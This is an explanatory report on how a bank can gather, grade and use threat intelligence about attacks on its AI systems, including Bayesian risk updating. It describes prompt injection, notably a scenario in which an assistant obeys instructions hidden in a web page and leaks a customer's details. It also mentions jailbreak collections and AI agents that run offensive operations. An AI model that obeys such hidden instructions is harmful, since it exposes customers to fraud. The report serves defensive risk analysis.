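The OC levels describe operations rather than groups, so the same gang can run an OC2 operation one day and an OC3 operation another. Insiders have far less money than other OC3 attackers, but they start with access. RAND puts them in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar investment to defending against the others.

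A model developer and a company that only uses models should plan for different levels of attacker. Developers own weights and research that a state might spend years trying to steal. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with frontier laboratories and government partners, sets out protection against OC5 operations. Its first edition covers measures that take years to prepare, such as putting up buildings and buying hardware. The experts RAND consulted worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery, planted job candidates and employees who talk too freely. A developer might therefore ask, "Which states are trying to recruit our researchers?" OC1 to OC3 is a more sensible range for the bank's AI systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the same three levels for ordinary crime, from an amateur attempting email fraud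 at OC1 to a ransomware syndicate at OC3.

An organization that plans for a low level of attacker can still face harmful attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts considered attacks through exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, social engineering and the software supply chain feasible even at OC1, because they depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. Many of the recorded attacks on AI systems began in one of these ways.

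AI has also made the lower levels harder to interpret. A RAND team gave people eight hours and a 2025 chatbot to solve a set of hacking challenges, and almost nobody solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, which solved each in under an hour with little guidance. Solving the whole set cost less than $20, or 2% of an OC1 attacker's maximum budget. The targets had no active defenders, so the result does not show that a novice could break into a well-defended system such as a bank's. But it suggests that an OC1 attacker can now exploit known flaws without needing someone else to write the code.

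Technical skill may also be a poor guide to which attackers are dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity. They scored each account on the actor's profile, the model's contribution and the impact. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), and the number of techniques used correlated only weakly with the total score (r = 0.27). The actor with the maximum score used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors, but had built software that let the model carry out much of the attack on its own. The score measures how concerning the use of AI was and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

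One alternative is to grade several of an attacker's attributes separately instead of assigning a single level. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, uses six: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Zhang designed the taxonomy for developers deciding whether to release a model's weights, but it also suits the bank's problem. A key thief might have modest skills and little money but excellent infrastructure, because resellers already run the gateways that turn stolen keys into income. The RAND level is still useful as shorthand for the board, and the six attributes can be recorded underneath for analysts.

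### The bank's own logs

The bank's own records are the best evidence of attacks on it, if it keeps the right ones. The gateway can record which application sent each request and with which key. The assistant's logs can show the customer's message, the documents the assistant retrieved and the accounts it looked up. Without the retrieved text, an analyst who finds a suspicious account lookup cannot trace the instruction that caused it.

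Agents need more detailed records than ordinary software does. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes that incident reports about agents include memory reads and writes, which help reveal tampering. It also proposes including a record of how agents delegated work to each other, which helps locate where a breach began. The bank can report these details only if it starts logging them before an incident.

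Even good gateway logs miss some attacks. If a thief copies a provider key and uses it from another computer, the requests go straight to the provider, bypassing the bank's gateway. The gateway's logs will look normal while the bill rises, so the bank also needs the provider's usage and billing records. The bank's own logs don't record attacks on other banks, which may be the only warning before the first attack on its own systems.

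### Public databases and catalogues

Krawczyk and colleagues, who work for the telecoms company Orange, reviewed public sources in March 2026 and divided them into three types. Vulnerability-oriented sources describe weaknesses, incident-oriented sources describe harm that has occurred, and adversary-oriented sources describe how attackers behave. In their informed opinion, based on a literature review rather than measurements, MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database (AIID) are the most mature and reliable sources.

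The Orange researchers counted 40 vulnerabilities in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, none from 2024. They called it promising but in need of contributors. AVID also covers ethics and performance, so an entry need not involve an attacker. For example, one 2025 report describes a model that gives a biased reading of a neutral sentence depending on which country it mentions. With so few entries, AVID can add an occasional example to the bank's files but cannot show what attackers currently prefer.

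AIID is the best-known incident-oriented source. It collects alleged harms and near-harms in which an AI system played a part, whether or not anyone intended them, so it includes accidents, such as an autonomous car killing a pedestrian, as well as attacks. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in AIID and 9,218 in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The gap is weak evidence of which is more complete, because the two define incidents differently and the OECD's monitor works from clusters of news articles.

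Both databases depend on news coverage, as does AIAAIC, a third collection that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analysed alongside them. If a bank replaces its stolen keys without publicity, the incident will not appear in any of the three. AIID's optional fields, which can record an attacker's intent or the cause of a failure, are mostly empty, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. An analyst who filters on them to find deliberate attacks will miss many, and should search the text instead.

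*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a newer collection, tries to fix part of this problem. Unlike AIID, it requires each record to describe the mechanism by which an agent failed, which makes the record more useful for designing a test.

A large "incident" count may also contain few attacks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares a popular list of risks with a collection of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had a usable label. Of these, 6,297 were advisories and notes about fixes from public vulnerability databases. An advisory shows that someone found a flaw, not that an attacker used it. The labels were also unstable. When the researchers classified a separate set of 46 incidents involving agents, they reproduced only 26% of the label assignments.

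To check whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, the bank can use CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. The list therefore works very well for deciding which gateway updates are urgent, and it includes the LiteLLM flaw that lets attackers run commands. But it can't include prompt injection as a general weakness, because that has no CVE number and no complete fix. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) shows how a sector can combine such a list with other evidence. It gives a technique top priority if at least ten threat entities use it, if at least six use it and it is hard to detect, or if it is linked to a listed flaw that ransomware attackers exploit.

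### MITRE ATLAS and technique maturity

ATLAS is the main adversary-oriented source. It groups techniques under tactics, as MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue does for ordinary systems, and adds defences and case studies. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 defences and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) gives 16 tactics and 84 techniques by November. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies, with help from banks including JPMorganChase and Lloyds. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, so the bank should record which version it used when it labels a report.

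Since September 2025, MITRE has also given each technique a maturity label. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system, and "realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

The label is a quick way to separate laboratory ideas from methods that criminals use. One real incident is enough for "realized", so the label does not mean that a technique is common or would work on a system like the bank's. A "feasible" technique may also be in use but unreported. The bank should use the label to decide which techniques to read about first, then look at the case studies behind it.

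ATLAS also does not replace ATT&CK, because attacks on AI systems usually pass through ordinary servers and accounts. Only 33 of the 333 ATT&CK techniques examined in the healthcare study had explicit cross-references to ATLAS, so its researchers had to infer the remaining links. The division between the catalogues is also becoming less clear, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces that the October version of ATT&CK includes techniques that focus on AI or use it.

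### Provider reports, vendor reports and honeypots

Model providers can read the requests that attackers send them, which almost nobody else can. They see much less of what then happens to the victim, and nothing of attackers who run an open model on their own computers. Like the work of Guru and colleagues, their reports mostly concern attackers who use AI, so the bank can use them as evidence about how skilled or fast its attackers might become.

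A provider's choice of cases also affects how far its findings can be trusted. The 832 accounts were only some of those Anthropic banned. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to map the activity onto ATT&CK, so the sample may leave out attackers who revealed little. The proportion of actors with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The bank should not conclude that its own risk rose by the same proportion.

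Security vendors learn about attacks from the machines they protect and the victims who hire them. Their reports often contain the best technical detail, as Microsoft's account of the gateway attack does, but their customers are not a random sample. For example, a company too small to hire an investigator may never learn how its keys were stolen.

Honeypots have the opposite problem. A decoy has no legitimate users, so almost any activity on it is suspicious, and its operator can record an attack from the first request. But the operator mostly learns about people who scan the internet for easy targets, as in Wiz's study, because an attacker who has chosen a particular bank has no reason to visit someone else's decoy. Honeypots are good evidence about the second of the bank's three questions. They are poor evidence about the first, because an exposed server does not browse the web as the bank's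 assistant does.

### Sharing groups

Some of the most useful reports never become public. Many sectors have information sharing and analysis centres, such as FS-ISAC for the financial sector, through which members warn one another about attacks. A member bank might learn within days that criminals attacked another bank's AI assistant, long before any report is published. These groups depend on what members notice and are willing to admit, and a bank that treats a manipulated assistant as a software error won't know it has an attack to report.

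Model developers have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum. Its director, Meserole (2026), lists its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", meaning model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced plans to use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

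The bank cannot simply join the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. For now, the bank can benefit only indirectly, through its three providers' safeguards. In contract negotiations, it can ask the providers to pass on warnings that affect customers.

In July, Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported on a US government group that would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about vulnerabilities. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) reported that, by October, CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project. Its absence is awkward because CISA runs many of the existing channels to such companies. In November, a US task force discussed how to encourage banks,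 energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The 2015 law that gives US companies legal protection when they share threat information was then close to expiring. If it lapses, some companies will probably share less.

A Frontier Model Forum (2026) issue brief warns against confusing voluntary sharing with incident reporting, which mainly serves oversight. A scheme that tries to do both may produce information that is too broad to act on or too narrow for a regulator. The bank should also keep the two separate, because it can warn its peers while many facts are still missing, but a formal report has to follow its own rules.

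### How reports are passed on

Organisations often exchange threat intelligence in STIX, a standard machine-readable format. A STIX file describes each item as an object, such as a threat actor, an attack pattern or an indicator, and links the objects. A report on a stolen provider key might link an unidentified actor to a method of theft, and the method to the network address that received the key. TAXII is a companion standard for sending these files between servers. MITRE distributes ATT&CK through both, as *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) notes, and ATLAS is also available in STIX, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

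Turning prose into STIX takes judgement. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) maps a collection of reports to 269 ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques. The researchers used language models to check the labels because having several experts relabel everything would have cost too much. Caveats are easy to lose in the conversion. Microsoft wrote that its evidence was consistent with two particular flaws, but a hurried analyst could record this as a definite link between the attack and the flaws. STIX's optional confidence field, from 0 to 100, can preserve some of the doubt. The analyst should also keep the original report.

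A separate set of labels, the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), tells recipients how far they may pass a report on:

| Label | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | As above, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
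| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

These labels can delay a repair. Suppose another bank sends a TLP:AMBER warning about a flaw in a gateway product. The product's maker is the receiving bank's supplier, not its client, so the receiving bank must ask the sender before forwarding the warning to the people who could fix the flaw. The labels also don't indicate whether a report is true.

### Matching suspect model files

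Even a trivial edit changes a file's exact hash, so Krawczyk and colleagues propose matching model files by similarity instead. In deep hashing, software extracts features of a model, such as patterns in its weights or its architecture, and converts them into a short string of ones and zeros. Similar models should get similar strings. The Hamming distance between two strings of the same length is the number of positions at which they differ.

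For example, suppose the bank has the 12-bit fingerprint of a known malicious model and wants to check two files that its developers have downloaded:

| File | Fingerprint | Hamming distance from the malicious model |
|---|---|---|
| Known malicious model | 1011 0010 1100 | 0 |
| Download A | 1011 0110 1101 | 2 |
| Download B | 0100 1011 0110 | 8 |

Download A differs at the sixth and twelfth positions. If the bank investigates anything with a distance of three or less, it will stop A and let B through.

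The threshold is a compromise. Two unrelated 12-bit strings have about a 7% chance of falling within a distance of three if each bit is random, so a bank that checks hundreds of downloads would waste a lot of time on false alarms. Longer fingerprints reduce that chance to about one in 26,000 with 64 bits and a threshold of 16, the same proportion.

A bigger problem for the proposal is that real models are not random. Many legitimate models are modified copies of a few popular ones. If an attacker adds a small piece of malicious code to a popular model's file, the weights will still match those of thousands of harmless copies. A fingerprint of the weights would either flag all the copies or miss the attack. The bank would need to separately compare the part of the file that can run code. The Orange researchers describe several hashing methods from malware analysis and image search but did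 not test any of them on malicious models. For now, a close match justifies quarantining and examining a file but does not prove that it is malicious.

Datasets for testing prompt injection have quality problems too. The Orange study cites an assessment by the security company HiddenLayer, which recommended four datasets, advised caution with two and recommended against five. One of those five, HackAPrompt, has 602,000 samples but no labels, so a defender who picks the largest dataset could end up with some of the least useful data.

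### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence analysts often grade reports with the Admiralty code, which uses a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the credibility of the particular claim.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
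| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The two parts of the rating are separate because good sources make mistakes and poor ones are sometimes right. An F means only that the analyst has no record to judge the source by, not that the source is bad. For example, a new researcher's detailed account of an attack might get F2.

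Public collections may use their own grades, which need translating. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026, hackingincidents.ai) tracks attacks in which the attacker used AI. "Confirmed" means that someone close to the case, such as the victim, a government, the lead investigator or the company behind the model, reports that AI was used and has direct evidence. "Strong" means that a credible security company or agency inferred it from traces such as the style of the code. "Suspected" covers thin or second-hand evidence. On 17 November 2026 the site listed 289 incidents, with 146 confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected.

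"Confirmed" on this site is a weaker standard than a 1 in the Admiralty code, because one party with good evidence is enough. Only 57 of the 289 incidents had two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed cases did not. An analyst would usually give such a case a 2. The site's grade also applies only to the use of AI, so the bank cannot use it to judge whether an AI system was the target. Some entries fit both descriptions because they concern stolen access to models.

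Analysts often mistake repeated reports for independent evidence. After Google published its September threat report, the bank's analysts could have read about it in SecurityWeek, CyberInsider, National CIO Review and Coker's article. All four drew on Google's report, though SecurityWeek named an attacker that two of the others did not. Analysts should trace each claim back to whoever observed it and count observers instead of articles. They should also check whether evidence from Wiz and Google's Mandiant overlaps before counting them as two independent sources, because Google agreed to buy Wiz in 2025. Calculating how much a second report should change a risk estimate belongs in the risk assessment.

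Vendors also have a commercial interest in what they report. A company that protects AI gateways benefits if gateways look dangerous, and a model provider benefits if readers think its safeguards work. Their reports are still worth using because few others have the data. Technical details such as file names and version numbers are fairly safe to rely on, because competitors can check them and have a reason to look for mistakes. Words such as "surge" and "unprecedented" deserve less trust unless the vendor gives the numbers and explains how it counted. Vendors may also leave out unflattering information, such as attacks that their own products failed to stop.

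Unreported attacks are harder to allow for because there is no report to grade. The bank can ask whether it would have heard about an attack if one had happened. Victims of stolen model access receive a large bill, so some of them call investigators, who publish their findings. A customer-service assistant that follows a hidden instruction may leave no sign that anyone notices. A lack of reports is therefore weaker evidence of safety from prompt injection than from stolen keys.

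Claims about who carried out an attack need their own grade. Analysts often identify a group partly by its habitual techniques, but AI agents can copy them. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes experiments in which agents worked from the profiles of named groups, including the Russian group APT28, on a simulated network. The researchers checked which of each group's documented techniques appeared. An attribution that rests on techniques alone should now probably get no better than a 3. The bank can often leave the attacker unnamed, since none of its three requirements depends on knowing who it was.

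### Grading one report

Microsoft's August report on the LiteLLM gateway is relevant to the second requirement, so the bank's head of infrastructure needs to know how far to trust it. An analyst could grade it as follows.

The analyst first establishes who observed the attack. Microsoft observed it through telemetry from the affected system, so this is an original report. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security software and AI services. But it has direct access and a long public record, and it separates what it saw from what it inferred. B is a fair grade for the source.

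The analyst then splits the report into claims, because they do not all have the same support.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders searched this gateway for provider keys and copied its database records | B2 | Microsoft has direct evidence, but no other investigator has described this intrusion |
| They got in through the two flaws that Microsoft names | B3 | The evidence fits, and attackers have used these flaws elsewhere, but Microsoft does not claim proof |
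| Attackers break into exposed LiteLLM gateways and look for keys | B1 | Wiz separately recorded this behaviour on its own decoys |

The most general claim gets the best grade because Wiz can confirm that attackers carry out this kind of attack, but not what happened on a server it never examined. The general claim also matters most to the bank. A single grade for the whole report would have hidden the difference between the claims, and someone might later have treated the two flaws as the established cause.

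Next, the analyst considers the report's relevance, which the grade does not cover. The report applies directly to the bank if it runs LiteLLM and outsiders can reach its gateway. If the bank runs another product behind a firewall, the report is just as credible but much less urgent.

Finally, the analyst records the grades, the date, the ATLAS version used for labelling and the part of the requirement that is still unanswered. The report helps explain how attackers get in. To find out how soon attacks begin after a flaw becomes public, the analyst can compare disclosure dates with the first attacks that honeypot operators record, and ask other members of the bank's sharing group when they first saw attempts.

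The requirement about web pages is further from being answered. Underhill's August article on criminal tools for indirect prompt injection might get a C3 until the analyst finds and grades the original research. Even if the claim is true, it is not the finding that the head of digital services agreed would change the decision, because it does not describe an attack on an assistant that can look up customer data.

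## Revising the risk assessment when a report arrives

A report about attackers matters to a risk assessment if it changes how often an organisation expects a successful attack or how much it expects to lose from one. A common formula combines the two:

**expected yearly loss = event frequency × loss per event**

An event is an attack that succeeds and causes the organisation a loss. Suppose the bank expects attackers to compromise its AI gateway once in 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year, at a cost of £2 million each time. Its expected yearly loss is £100,000. The bank will lose nothing in most years and about £2 million in a bad one, but the average helps it compare this risk with others and with the price of a defence.

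The frequency of losses depends on how often attackers try and how often they succeed. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide to enterprise risk management (ERM), gives the example of a health information system. Its owner has threat intelligence about a group that attacks similar databases, and uses it to put the chance of becoming a target at 70%. Internal tests and network scans suggest a 30% chance that an attack would succeed, so the chance of a loss is 70% × 30% = 21%. A breach would cost about $1.3 million if the attackers destroyed the data and $2.5 million if they disclosed it, which gives an expected loss of $273,000 to $525,000. These figures leave out further losses, such as those from customers who later leave or sue.

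Different kinds of intelligence change different parts of the formula:

| What the bank learns | What it can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's interest in what the bank holds | Frequency of attempts | Criminals pay more for stolen model access |
| New tools | Frequency of attempts, and sometimes the chance of success | Ready-made teams of attacking agents |
| A new method or flaw | Chance of success | A flaw that lets an outsider skip the gateway's login |
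| What attackers do once inside | Loss per event | Intruders copy every stored key as well as mining cryptocurrency |
| Other victims' costs | Loss per event | Fraudulent model use of more than $100,000 in a day |

One report can move likelihood and impact in opposite directions. If thieves switch from extortion to quietly reselling model access, attacks may become more common, but each may cost the bank less. If the bank finds a known attacker's file on its own gateway, it should investigate before revising the risk assessment, because the attack may already have happened.

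### Updating a belief about an attacker

Suppose the bank's analysts think there is a 10% chance that a certain criminal group will target banks' AI systems. Then a member of the bank's sharing group reports that the criminals have been looking for people who know how banks set up their gateways.

The analysts estimate a 40% chance of receiving such a report if the group plans to target banks, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The second figure isn't zero because criminals boast and witnesses misunderstand what they see. The report is four times as likely if the group plans to target banks, and statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio.

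Of 1,000 groups like this one, about 100 would plan to target banks, and 40 of those would prompt a report. Of the 900 without such a plan, 90 would also prompt a report. Since 40 of the 130 reports would be about a group with a real plan, the analysts should now give the claim a probability of 40/130, or about 31%.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 31% again. The probability is still below half because the claim was improbable to begin with, so false alarms still outnumber real plans. Many people would guess a higher figure because "four times likelier" sounds close to proof.

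Analysts' grades for the source and the claim help them choose the likelihood ratio. A confirmed claim from a well-placed source might justify a ratio well above four. A report that would be just as likely if the claim were false has a ratio of one, so it doesn't change the risk assessment.

A week later, a trade website publishes the same story. If its reporter only copied the first report, the article would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so its likelihood ratio is one and the probability of the claim should stay at 31%. An analyst who mistakes the article for independent evidence will multiply the odds by four again, to 16 to 9, and raise the probability to 64%. If the reporter also spoke to a second witness who had heard most of the story from the first, the ratio might be 1.5, which would raise the probability from 31% to 40%.

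The mistake can be expensive. Suppose that if the group does target banks, it has a 20% chance of attacking this bank's gateway within a year, and an attack has a 30% chance of succeeding. If each successful attack costs £2 million, the expected yearly loss from this group was £12,000 before any report. The first report raises it to about £37,000. Counting a website's copy of that report as independent evidence raises it to about £77,000, so the bank might spend an extra £40,000 a year without any new evidence.

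### Updating a frequency

A frequency can take any value above zero, unlike a single belief, which is either true or false. Analysts often describe their uncertainty about a frequency with a Gamma distribution, a curve with two settings. The first, the shape, works like a number of past events. The second works like the amount of gateway use in which they happened, measured in gateway-years (one gateway in use for one year).

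The bank's starting estimate, or prior, has a shape of 0.5 and 10 gateway-years, as if the bank had seen half a compromise in ten years of running one gateway. The mean is 0.5/10, or 0.05 a year. These small settings make the prior easy for new evidence to move. To update it, the analysts add the new compromises to the top and the new experience to the bottom:

**new mean = (0.5 + compromises) ÷ (10 + gateway-years)**

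Suppose the bank's sharing group says that members have suffered six gateway compromises. The effect depends on how many gateways the members were running, and for how long:

| Evidence | Calculation | Mean frequency per year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.5 ÷ 10 | 0.05 | £100,000 |
| Six compromises in 60 gateway-years | 6.5 ÷ 70 | 0.093 | About £186,000 |
| Six compromises in 600 gateway-years | 6.5 ÷ 610 | 0.011 | About £21,000 |

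The effect of the six compromises on the bank's estimate depends on how many gateway-years they occurred over. If 40 members each ran one gateway for 18 months, the total is 60 gateway-years and the estimate nearly doubles. If there were 400 members, the total is 600 gateway-years and the estimate falls by almost four-fifths, even though the bank has just learned of six compromises.

Published counts seldom include the number of systems exposed. Companies that investigate break-ins know how many victims called them, and honeypot operators know how many attacks their decoys received, but neither usually knows how many real gateways were running at the time. Incident databases have the same gap. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) estimates the probabilities of four kinds of attack from recorded incidents at small and medium-sized US businesses.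 It adds one to the number of incidents of each kind, then divides by the total number of incidents plus the number of categories. Lost or stolen equipment, with 96 incidents, gets 11%. This figure is a share of the recorded incidents, and it would be the same whether they came from ten thousand businesses or ten million. It can help a business decide which kind of attack to consider first, but not estimate its chance of suffering one this year.

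Whether a defence is worth buying can depend on the missing number. Suppose the bank could halve the frequency of gateway compromises by paying £60,000 a year for extra protection. The protection would save about £93,000 a year if the six compromises came from 60 gateway-years, but only about £11,000 if they came from 600. It breaks even at a frequency of 0.06 compromises a year, which corresponds to just under 100 gateway-years. The bank can therefore ask the sharing group whether its members' total was clearly above or below 100, which is much easier to answer than a request for an exact count.

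The calculation also assumes that compromises happen independently and at a steady rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. A tampered software package breaks this assumption because it can compromise many gateways in the same week. If all six members installed the same bad update, they suffered one campaign, and the bank learns less about the yearly frequency from it than it would from six separate break-ins.

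### Adjusting for the bank's own exposure

The 60 gateway-years are useful only if the other members' gateways resemble the bank's. Suppose five of the six compromises came through management pages that outsiders could reach, and the sixth came through a tampered package. If the bank's management pages are closed to outsiders, the analysts could count only the package compromise. The mean would be 1.5/70, or 0.021 a year, and the expected loss about £43,000. Both figures are probably too low, because attackers who find one route closed may try another. Counting each of the five as a fifth of a compromise gives 0.036 a year and about £71,000. The weight of a fifth is a judgement, so the analysts should record it so that the head of infrastructure can challenge it.

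Allowing for unnoticed compromises raises the estimate. If members detect only half of their compromises, 60 gateway-years of operation count as only 30 gateway-years of observation. The mean rises to 6.5/40, or about 0.16 a year, and the expected loss to £325,000.

The bank should also check that both factors in the formula describe the same kind of event. If some members counted any intruder on the server as a compromise, but the £2 million is the estimated loss when an intruder steals keys and data, multiplying them will overstate the loss. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) proposes counting an attack as a loss only if it meets a threshold, such as being "material" enough that a US public company must disclose it.

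Many security teams use EPSS, a public model that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw. Its estimates are global, so they cannot directly show how likely one organisation is to suffer an incident. As future work, the same paper suggests converting the frequency of exploitation into a frequency of attacks on the organisation, and then into a frequency of losses. The organisation would start each conversion with an industry figure and adjust it after investigating its own alerts.

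Suppose the bank estimates from industry experience that two in ten attempts to get through its gateway will succeed. Its monitoring team then investigates ten attempts and finds that all of them failed. Adding these to the industry figure gives two in 20, so the bank would halve its estimate. But the team can investigate only the attempts it noticed, and the most skilful intruders are the most likely to escape notice. A red-team test avoids much of this bias because the testers know about every attempt they made.

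*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) scores an organisation on its exposure, its ability to trace what happens on its systems, attackers' motivation to target it and how up to date its systems are, then combines the scores into an indicator of likelihood that stays within fixed limits. Outside reports mainly affect the motivation score, and the organisation can work out most of the rest from its own records. A bank can use the indicator to compare its position with a year earlier. But the indicator isn't a frequency, so the bank can't multiply it by the loss from an incident, such as £2 million, to get an expected loss.

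### Ageing

Older evidence should count for less because attackers, software and defences change. One simple method is to give evidence a half-life. With a half-life of one year, two-year-old evidence counts a quarter as much as new evidence, so six compromises in 60 gateway-years become 1.5 in 15. The mean is then 2/25, or 0.08 a year, instead of 0.093.

If the same evidence came from 600 gateway-years, ageing would raise the estimate slightly, from 0.011 to 0.0125. In both cases the estimate moves back towards the prior of 0.05. It should, because a bank that has stopped learning about an attacker has become less certain about the risk without becoming safer. People who delete old reports from the risk register often wrongly treat the risk as gone.

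A lack of new reports can also be evidence. In the example of the group that might target banks, the analysts expected a report 40% of the time if the plan was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. If those figures apply to each quarter, a quarter without a report is 60% likely if the plan is real and 90% likely if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of two-thirds. One quiet quarter lowers the estimated probability that the plan is real from 31% to 23%, and a second lowers it to about 16%. This works only for activity that somebody would notice and report. For hidden instructions, the ratio for a quiet quarter is close to one, so the analysts should barely change their estimate.

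The facts in a threat report go out of date at different speeds. A network address may be useless within days, while an attacker's motive can last for years. A report about a software flaw may become more important at first. NIST warns that a flaw's severity rises "exponentially" after the flaw becomes public, but gives no data for the rate. Once the bank has fixed the flaw and checked that nobody got in before the fix, the report has little further effect on its estimate.

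Guru and colleagues' study of accounts at Anthropic offers some evidence of how quickly intelligence about methods goes out of date. The most common techniques hardly changed between the two halves of the study year, and the median actor used a model for 16 techniques in both. Some activity shifted from preparing attacks to carrying them out. Observations of actors listing a victim's accounts rose by 8.9%, while those of actors developing tools fell by 12%. A list of common methods may therefore stay useful for a year. The share of actors rated as medium risk or higher rose sharply between the two halves, so an estimate of how dangerous the attackers are probably needs revising at least every six months, even if better detection explains part of the rise.

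None of these studies measured a half-life for attacks on AI systems, so the bank should try several values, such as six months and two years, and see whether the decision changes.

### Ranges instead of single figures

A mean frequency of 0.05 could be a well-supported estimate or close to a guess. The Gamma distribution shows how uncertain the bank is by giving a range as well as a mean. The bank believes there is a 90% chance that the true frequency lies within the range shown in the table below.

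| Evidence | Mean | 90% range per year | Range of expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.05 | 0.0002 to 0.19 | £400 to £384,000 |
| Six in 60 gateway-years | 0.093 | 0.042 to 0.16 | £84,000 to £319,000 |
| Six in 600 gateway-years | 0.011 | 0.005 to 0.018 | £10,000 to £37,000 |

The range in the first row shows that the estimate is little better than a guess, which a board member who saw only "£100,000" would not know. The range also helps with the decision about the £60,000 defence. Before the report, there was about a 27% chance that the true frequency of compromises was high enough for the defence to pay for itself. With six compromises in 60 gateway-years, the chance is about 82%.

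The loss per event is uncertain too. In a three-point estimate, experts choose low, most likely and high figures, and analysts give the most likely figure four times the weight of each of the others. If the bank's experts choose £0.5 million, £1.5 million and £5.5 million, the weighted average is (0.5 + 4 × 1.5 + 5.5) ÷ 6, or £2 million. The high figure might be for a case in which the intruder uses the stolen keys for weeks and customers' data appears online.

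The highest frequency and the highest loss rarely occur together, so analysts should not treat their product as the worst case. They can use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a frequency and a loss from their ranges and calculates the year's cost. After ten thousand simulated years, the bank can see how many cost nothing and how many cost more than, say, £3 million. At a frequency of 0.093 a year, about 91% of years would have no compromise.

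### When there are too few cases for a rate

For some risks, the bank has no useful count. For example, it knows of no well-supported case of criminals using a web page to manipulate an assistant that can look up customer accounts, and it doesn't know how many such assistants exist. A Gamma calculation would therefore mostly return the analysts' prior.

A written scenario is more useful here. NIST recommends describing the asset, the threat, the weakness that makes the attack possible and the consequence. For the bank, this might be: "A fraudster hides instructions in a web page. The assistant reads the page, treats the instructions as orders and reveals a customer's details, which the fraudster uses to impersonate the customer." The analysts can then check each part. For instance, they can strike out the scenario if the assistant can't reach any account except that of the person it is talking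 to.

The bank can then work out how often incidents would have to happen to justify a defence. Suppose that turning off web reading would cost £40,000 a year in extra staff time, and that an incident of this kind would cost £500,000. Turning it off would be worthwhile if the bank expected more than 0.08 incidents a year, or one every twelve and a half years. Experts who can't name a frequency can often say whether they expect an incident more or less often than that. If they disagree, the head of digital services knows to ask for further intelligence on that question. A cheaper defence, such as blocking account lookups after the assistant has read an outside page, would be justified at a lower frequency.

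The experts should answer separately before they discuss the question. NIST suggests collecting individual judgements, as in the Delphi technique, because people may be unwilling to be the only one in a group who is worried or unworried. It also warns against availability bias, the tendency to focus on dangers one has recently read or heard about, which threat reports can easily cause. An expert who read about hidden instructions that morning will probably give a higher estimate than one who read about tampered packages, even if both know the same facts. One remedy is to ask for an estimate before showing the report, then ask how much the report should change it.

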